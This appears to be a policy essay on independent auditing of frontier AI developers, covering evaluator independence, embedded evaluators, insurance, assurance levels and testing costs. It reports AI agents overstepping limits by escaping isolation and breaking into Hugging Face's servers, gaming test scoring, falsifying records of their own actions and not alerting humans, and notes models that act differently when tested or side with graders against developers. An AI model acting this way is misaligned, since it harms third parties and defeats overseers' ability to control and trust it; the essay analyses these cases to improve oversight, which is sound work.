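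He finds similar weaknesses in accounting. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud came out, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If there were only a few IVOs, governments could be just as reluctant to destroy one.

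The ratings failure is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned some agencies to a different system for comparison. The agencies may also have made honest mistakes, for example by underestimating how many borrowers would default at the same time. So we can't tell how much of the failure came from who paid the agencies. The episode does show that a government licence and several competitors do not guarantee honest assessments.

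Scholl points out that people buying a building usually want strict fire rules, because they bear the loss if it burns down. AI could be worse in this respect. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the customer, so some customers may prefer a verifier that asks for as little as possible.

But people can expose some false passes in AI much faster. Amazon's researchers got round some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. An auditor that had certified those safeguards as unbreakable would have been embarrassed just as quickly. A false claim that a model poses little risk of causing a pandemic, however, might survive for years, and the first clear evidence against it could be the pandemic itself. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest for the rarest and worst harms.

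### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked every frontier AI developer to let a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, work inside the company with continuing access much like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this. Evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

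Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports two objections to auditors working closely with a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warns that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are reasons to have someone outside the building review the auditors' conclusions, but not to keep auditors out, since an auditor who never talks to staff will miss a lot.

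The other objection is about redaction. Some redaction is justified, because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Chiodo therefore goes too far when he believes that a company that reserves the right to withhold material has already failed on safety. Edwards makes a better point, that companies will redact for political and commercial reasons, not technical ones. A company and an evaluator may honestly disagree about whether a detail is a trade secret or evidence of danger, and it is often both. An official with the right clearance could read the disputed passage and decide.

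Negotiations over these terms were difficult. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, so the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but make evaluators somewhat less independent, because staff speak less freely when a colleague is listening and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

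On 15 October Anthropic announced fairly good terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood accepted for their summer work at OpenAI.

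Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards, so SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable in its review. Anthropic says it needs time to establish a working relationship with new evaluators, which is reasonable, but an outside body could decide when they are ready.

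Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law. This could remove a developer's power to end the relationship, but the developer would keep a lot of influence if it could still choose the evaluator.

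### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on a developer's employees to explain what the auditors are looking at, and the developer can fire those employees. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and made Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, its main technical contact. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

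OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. It denied ever dismissing an employee for raising concerns.

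The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It traces the investigation to a 1 September news report that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, of leaking the information. They examined the researchers' phones and saw that some researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

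The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing a draft. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself.

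OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes they mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Greenblatt's several roles make the case harder to judge. He had publicly called for an investigation into the incident before METR contracted him to help analyse the logs and later hired him. None of this is evidence that he did anything wrong, but a company could reasonably want to separate his work for the auditor from his conversations with its employees about how the industry should design models.

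The dismissals could make auditing harder even if OpenAI was right. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the three researchers' request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would also protect the company's secrets better than leaving employees to guess. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but employees would still need legal protection from retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act does not give them.

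The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. Instead, on 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. The projects are short, OpenAI limits who the evaluators can talk to, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

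Apollo's terms illustrate the compromise. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule guards against publishing one employee's misunderstanding as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

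An evaluator that hopes to be bought by a developer has a strong reason to please it, even if it owns none of the developer's shares and charges no fee. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

### Comparing the remedies

Central assignment does the most to limit the developer's power to choose its auditor. Anthropic's June proposal would have evaluators rated and assigned to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping", and would bar financial ties between them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition meant to make private verifiers innovative. This is true if every licensed verifier gets the same share of the work. But the assigning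 body could give more work to verifiers that find more real problems, so they would compete for its approval rather than the developers'.

A body that oversees verifiers would need to recognise good work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that governments can. He argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a government with enough expertise to police verifiers would have little reason to use them.

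Checking an audit usually takes less work than doing one, which weakens his objection. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings. Checkers need to be about as skilled as the auditors, but there can be far fewer of them. An administration could also assign friendly verifiers to companies it liked, so picking at random from the qualified verifiers would be safer than letting an official choose.

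Pooled fees do little on their own. If developers paid into a common fund but chose their own auditors, a strict auditor would still risk losing its $20 million client. A pool does stop developers from bargaining fees down until a thorough audit is impossible, so it works best with central assignment of auditors, as in Gujarat.

Rotation gives an auditor and a developer less time to become close. If an auditor serves one fixed term and can't return, it also has no contract renewal to protect. But an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and its successor has to start again. If developers choose the successors, an auditor known for strictness will still lose work elsewhere. Rotating individuals within an evaluator is less disruptive, but it requires enough staff. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level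 access to assess AI risks* noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while METR has six people at Anthropic.

#### Mandatory insurance

Weil would hold verifiers financially responsible for their mistakes by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer, or specialists it hired, would assess the risk. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the resulting claims, even if no regulator noticed the error. Government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay.

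Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of consumer products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electricity because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, which isn't the case for frontier AI. He prefers the example of US car insurers, who fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because the insurers pay for the injuries.

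Weil argues that insurers could cover frontier models despite having little data on past harm from them, because they have covered other new risks, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, by charging more where they were uncertain. Developers could then lower their premiums by making their models easier to evaluate. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, and a large change, such as a new frontier training run, would prompt a fresh assessment.

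Rare catastrophes are a more serious difficulty, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer that can pay at most $20 billion has an expected loss of only $20 million a year, or 2% of the total. Even a premium that accurately reflected the insurer's exposure would leave out the other 98%. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any private insurer could pay.

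He offers several partial answers. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage any of them causes, as US nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Government could cover losses above a limit, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. Sharing the cost of damage would give developers a reason to watch one another, but a government guarantee could make them less careful unless they paid for it.

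Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce catastrophic risk. This is plausible for security and containment, since the same weakness that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face could let more capable agents cause much more harm. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because an insurer that mostly pays claims over faulty software and stolen data has little reason to ask how well a model answers virology questions.

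For the risks that premiums don't reflect, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep "targeted public oversight". This weakens one of his main arguments for insurance, which is that government would not need the expertise to judge which models are safe. Government would still need that expertise for the catastrophes that insurers can't afford to cover.

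## What an auditor must see and what tests can establish

An insurer, a licensed verifier or a government inspector will learn little if it has the same access as an ordinary customer, even if it has no ties to the developer. With much better access, it still has to rely on tests that measure some things well and others hardly at all.

### Kinds of access

The table runs from the shallowest kind of access to the deepest. Each row assumes that the auditor has only that kind.

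| What the auditor gets | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | The released model refuses a given list of requests for help with cyberattacks | The underlying model is unable to carry out those attacks |
| The model without its safeguards | The model fails a virology test even when nothing makes it refuse | The safeguards on the released version will stop a determined attacker |
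| The model's weights and internal activity | A given amount of retraining does not bring back an ability the company says it removed | The company has no more dangerous model elsewhere |
| Internal documents and logs | The company's records show that it ran the tests it described before release | The records are complete |
| Interviews with staff | Staff know the procedure for halting a release and say they follow it | The model has no dangerous ability that staff have missed |

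Tests of the public model are useful because most criminals would use that version. But a model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and an auditor with only public access can't test what the company hasn't released. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three recent models that Anthropic was using internally but had not released, so no customer could have examined them.

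Brundage and colleagues think auditors need a version of the system without safeguards to estimate the upper limit of its risk, which is the risk if someone defeats the company's filters and the model's training to refuse. Auditors also need the ordinary version, because a dangerous model with strong safeguards may be safer in practice than a weaker model with poor ones.

Auditors have white-box access when they can inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and what happens inside the model as it works, and black-box access when they can only send requests and read the replies. With white-box access, they can look for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, or retrain it to see what it could do. Developers are reluctant to allow this because anyone who copies the weights has the model. To reduce this risk, an auditor can work on monitored computers in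 the developer's office, or use software that runs private tests on a model the auditor never directly handles. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such software by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

An auditor who sees only documents depends on whoever wrote them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Such reviewers can find flaws in a company's argument but have to take its facts on trust. For another section of the same report, Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's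 mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two sections cover different risks, so comparing the reviews does not isolate the effect of deeper access, but an outsider probably could not have reached the conclusion about the threshold from the company's summary alone.

Staff can tell an auditor which documents matter and whether anyone follows them. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, was exaggerating when he told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Staff are less reliable when asked to measure something. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, a figure given without a margin of error. METR also had the company's benchmark scores, which measure something different.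 These had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

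| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the inside of key systems, internal records, and interviews across several teams | Problems in areas it did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
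| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The lower levels are meant to catch a company's mistakes, while catching deliberate deception takes a higher level. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company tells it. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers get, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor would track the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and would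 suit an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1. They counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach even that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best in the world. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if people invested heavily in the necessary technology.

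METR's autumn work at Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, including months of access, internal data and interviews. But it focused on how AI is speeding up research, so it was at most one part of a moderate-assurance audit of the company.

The levels could also make laws more precise. Illinois, for example, doesn't specify how deep its annual audits must go. If a legislature named a minimum level, a developer could not present a three-week test as a full audit. The law would also need a rule for developers that withhold access. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing one from accounting, where an auditor who is refused evidence without a good reason draws an unfavourable conclusion.

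### Auditing the company as well as the model

Suppose an auditor correctly finds that Company A's main chatbot is safe. Company A may still be running a riskier, unreleased research model. Next week its engineers may connect the chatbot to a new tool that lets it do more damage. Many copies of the chatbot, each harmless alone, may cause harm when they work together. Or thieves may steal the weights from a badly protected server and run the model without filters.

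Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for concluding that a whole company is safe because one part of it passed an audit. To avoid this, they want auditors to examine a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a developer can't account for some of its computing power, it may be training a model in secret, or it may not know what its own staff are doing. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether people feel able to do so in practice.

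An audit of everything takes longer, and parts of it go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. An audit report would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if any of them stopped being true. This is sensible, but it means a company can't earn a lasting safety certificate.

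### Presence and absence

When a model writes a working program to break into a computer, the tester knows it has that ability. A failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. The tester may infer that the model lacks the ability, but the strength of that inference depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out everything the model can do.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is

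(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 37% chance of seeing no success. After 100 failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%. At the 1% rate, a criminal who ran the same model 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, though they would have to recognise the success.

More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but *p* also depends on the tester's skill. Better instructions, more tools, a larger computing budget or some retraining might raise the success rate from almost zero to 50%. Ten thousand failures with clumsy instructions are therefore weaker evidence of inability than they seem. A tester can strengthen that evidence by showing that the model also fails at easier steps the task requires, but someone may still find a way to do the task without those steps.

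Good elicitation takes time, which outside testers rarely get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A careful evaluator will therefore report the limits of its test, saying, for example, that it found no evidence of an ability in three weeks with black-box access. A company should not shorten this to "the model can't do it" in a press release.

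Tests of how a model tends to behave have the same problem. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 test scenarios, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. If customers use the model ten million times a day, that still allows for up to 3,000 failures a day. The 0.03% figure also holds only if the scenarios resemble what customers do.

A positive result must also be interpreted carefully, because a novice with good answers to virology questions would still need equipment and practical skill to produce a virus.

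### How well tests predict behaviour

Several evaluators said in 2026 that their results often fail to predict how models behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings". Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that accuracy gets worse as testers move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Models can also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

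In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is especially doubtful about tests for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, says no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine its overseers. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, or how well a model follows human intentions, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on such tests. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is a science to support either.

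The same evaluators still see some value in testing. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to serve a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. Both views are compatible with Cotra's, because researchers can learn a lot about today's models and still be unable to quantify the chance that next year's will cause a disaster.

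### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is the best public example of what auditors can and can't achieve with deep access. The attack began during a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software by exploiting a particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher on contract spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' unedited reasoning.

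They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

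Roughly 95% of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an auditor who tested only OpenAI's products would have missed that model. METR believes the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so testing the model one copy at a time might also have missed the danger.

#### How more data changed the findings

The investigation was supposed to last two days, and the team began with about 80 transcripts, which are records of what an agent thought and did. By the end of the first visit OpenAI had supplied about 200 more, along with the full contents of the message board, but too late for the team to analyse them properly. On the second visit the team checked how complete its evidence was by picking messages at random and trying to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three.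 OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the team back a third time and provided a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The team discovered only on this visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained falsifications, all in small and obvious experiments. An earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR could truthfully have reported that it had found no falsified records.

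OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back and for supplying data that made its own agents look worse. But OpenAI decided each time whether to do so, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first visit without breaking its agreement.

#### What stayed out of reach

METR could not run the main model, so it could not test whether the model would repeat its behavior or do worse in other circumstances. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw no sign of redaction.

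The agreement also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, and METR notes that this continued after 13 July. METR did not investigate either matter. It also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical account on the same day as METR's report. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not confirm its claims.

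Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. Another company's model would not have had that conflict of interest, but it would still have been prone to mistakes.

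METR could establish in detail what many agents did, but it was less able to rule out behavior it didn't find. It reported that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, then warned that its searches could have missed a few much more serious cases. The report is not enough to certify that OpenAI's agents are now safe, and METR did not claim it was.

### What a standard can reasonably demand

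These limits apply to every arbiter. Even a government, which may have the power to demand every document a company holds, can't obtain a measurement that nobody knows how to make. Suppose a law required the chance of serious misbehaviour to be below one in a million per use. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure, all representative of real use. No such trials exist for a rare catastrophe, so a verifier applying the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would have to estimate its probability largely by judgement.

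Some standards can still govern outcomes, such as a minimum refusal rate on a fixed list of requests. A legislature can also require stronger safeguards as soon as any competent tester brings out a dangerous ability, since that finding is hard to dispute. A failure to bring out the ability should count for less, and only if the tester had enough time and access. The rule should also specify what happens in doubtful cases, such as when METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold. When OpenAI tested Astra, it counted refusals as successes, which is a good precedent because it treated an ability OpenAI couldn't rule out as present.

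When nobody can measure a risk well, a standard has to govern the developer's conduct instead. It can require the developer to give outside testers 20 working days to test, keep complete logs of what its agents do, protect its model weights and report incidents by a deadline. An auditor can check most of this from records and interviews.

The Hugging Face incident suggests a more specific rule. By OpenAI's account, heavy activity by its agents caused an outage in a shared system on 4 July, and its staff began a security investigation the next day. Staff paused some tests, wiped the system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, the agents had set up new message boards. A conduct standard could have required someone outside the team to confirm, before the restart, that the agents could no longer communicate. That check might also have failed, but an auditor could have established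 whether anyone had done it.

A company can follow every step in a conduct standard and still release a dangerous model, and auditors might end up checking only that each step was signed off. The standards should therefore change when an incident exposes a gap in them or when researchers find a better measurement. Cotra's argument for transparency applies here because other researchers can improve a method only if they can see the evidence and reasoning behind its results. An auditor's conclusion that rests mostly on private judgement may be correct, but the people writing the next standard can't learn much from it.

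## What verification costs and who can pay for it

Testing a model thoroughly costs money, and developers have far more of it than the people who examine their models. Many supporters of outside checking conclude that government must pay. Clark made an early version of this argument to the US Senate in September 2022. Training a frontier model then cost up to tens of millions of dollars, so only a few organisations, mostly private companies, could build one. Universities had run most of the largest AI experiments until about 2010, but by 2022 few academics could afford to build or study such models. Clark asked Congress to pay for shared computing power so that academics could test and analyse models close to the frontier.

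Clark was talking mainly about universities, but people now make the same argument about non-profit evaluators. It depends on four premises:

1. Frontier models cost so much that only a few private companies can build them.
2. Examining one takes more computing power than outsiders can afford.
3. Only government can supply that power without making outsiders less independent.
4. Computing power is the main thing outsiders lack.

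The first premise is even more clearly true than it was in 2022. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands.

The second premise is weaker, because studying a model can cost much less than building one. Clark's own testimony contains two examples of cheap outside testing. In the Gender Shades project, researchers found biases in facial recognition systems that companies were already selling. They needed photographs and access to the systems, but no supercomputer. After OpenAI released GPT-3, people discovered just by using it that it could do basic programming.

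### What each kind of examination costs

The costs below are rough, and two of them are illustrative calculations explained in the text.

| Activity | Rough cost | Can a non-profit pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a finished model through one test, once | Less than $1 to about $9,500 | Yes |
| Retraining a model to bring out dangerous abilities | Varies widely, and few outsiders could run a worst-case experiment | Sometimes |
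| Studying a model's internals | About $115,000 a month for 64 rented chips | The larger ones can, if they get the weights |
| Repeating a tenth of the original training | $5 million to $10 million | Hardly ever |
| Employing ten experts for a year | About $4.6 million | A few can |

**Querying a finished model** is the cheapest form of verification. An evaluator gives the model tasks and grades its output. Hugging Face's figures for one run of a test range from 12 cents, for the cheapest agent on a set of scientific coding problems, to about $9,500, for a test in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one run of a software engineering test cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.

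Testing an agent once is rarely enough, because agents are inconsistent. In one customer service test, an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single attempt succeeded on only 25% in all eight of eight attempts. The researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once. Hugging Face estimates that running each test eight times would have cost about $320,000.

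The cost also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. An evaluator can save a lot of money by choosing well. But to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, it has to try several combinations, including some expensive ones.

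**Retraining a model** can be much harder to afford. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this work because few organisations apart from major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. This is probably the best evidence for Clark's argument. Once the weights were public, nobody needed OpenAI's permission to retrain the model, but most outsiders still couldn't have run the same experiment.

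Outside evaluators can run smaller experiments when a developer cooperates. Apollo Research retrained several versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of its training, to see whether they would side with their grader against the developer's wishes. In one scenario, a late version did so 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

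**Studying a model's internals** requires running it on hardware where the evaluator can observe its computations. Hugging Face assumes that an H100, a common data-centre chip, costs $2.50 an hour. If a large model needed 64 of them, running it continuously for a month would cost about $115,000. METR could pay that, but the developer would still have to provide the weights.

A trial in the summer of 2026 suggests that handling weights safely costs more in legal work and code review than in computing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage founded, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps its contents encrypted while it works. Google could not see the test questions and AVERI could not see the weights. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, by an estimate based on Nvidia's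 measurements. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code, according to the technical report on the trial. However, the trial did not involve securing a cluster of chips or letting a researcher look inside the model, because Flash-Lite is small enough to run on one chip and AVERI only asked it questions.

Repeating part of the training is the only activity that most non-profits clearly cannot afford. If the original run cost $50 million to $100 million, repeating a tenth of it would cost $5 million to $10 million, even if nothing went wrong. The evaluator would also need the developer's data and methods.

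If developers give them access, outsiders can often learn the same things without repeating anything, which saves millions of dollars in computing. Apollo argues that a model may scheme against its developer partway through training, then learn to hide it before the final version is tested. Apollo wants outsiders to examine saved copies from different stages, along with the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. They could do this during training, without delaying a release. OpenAI has agreed to some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four evaluators working with the company can get saved copies, source code and training data where their work requires them.

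Experts are expensive too. When AVERI launched in January, it wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). That is about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. Ten such people would cost $4.6 million a year, enough to repeat the leaderboard's $40,000 set of tests 115 times.

Some tests also need expensive materials. The head of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 20 flaws, that information alone would cost $1 million to $2 million.

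### The price of ruling out a rare failure

Even cheap queries become expensive when an evaluator wants to rule out something rare. Suppose it wants to show that an agent tries to break out of its test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the number of clean runs it needs is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 runs without a failure. At an illustrative $10 a run, the test costs $300,000. If the agent fails once, the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no further failure, to make the same claim, which costs $470,000. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $30,000, and ruling out 1 in a million would cost $30 million.

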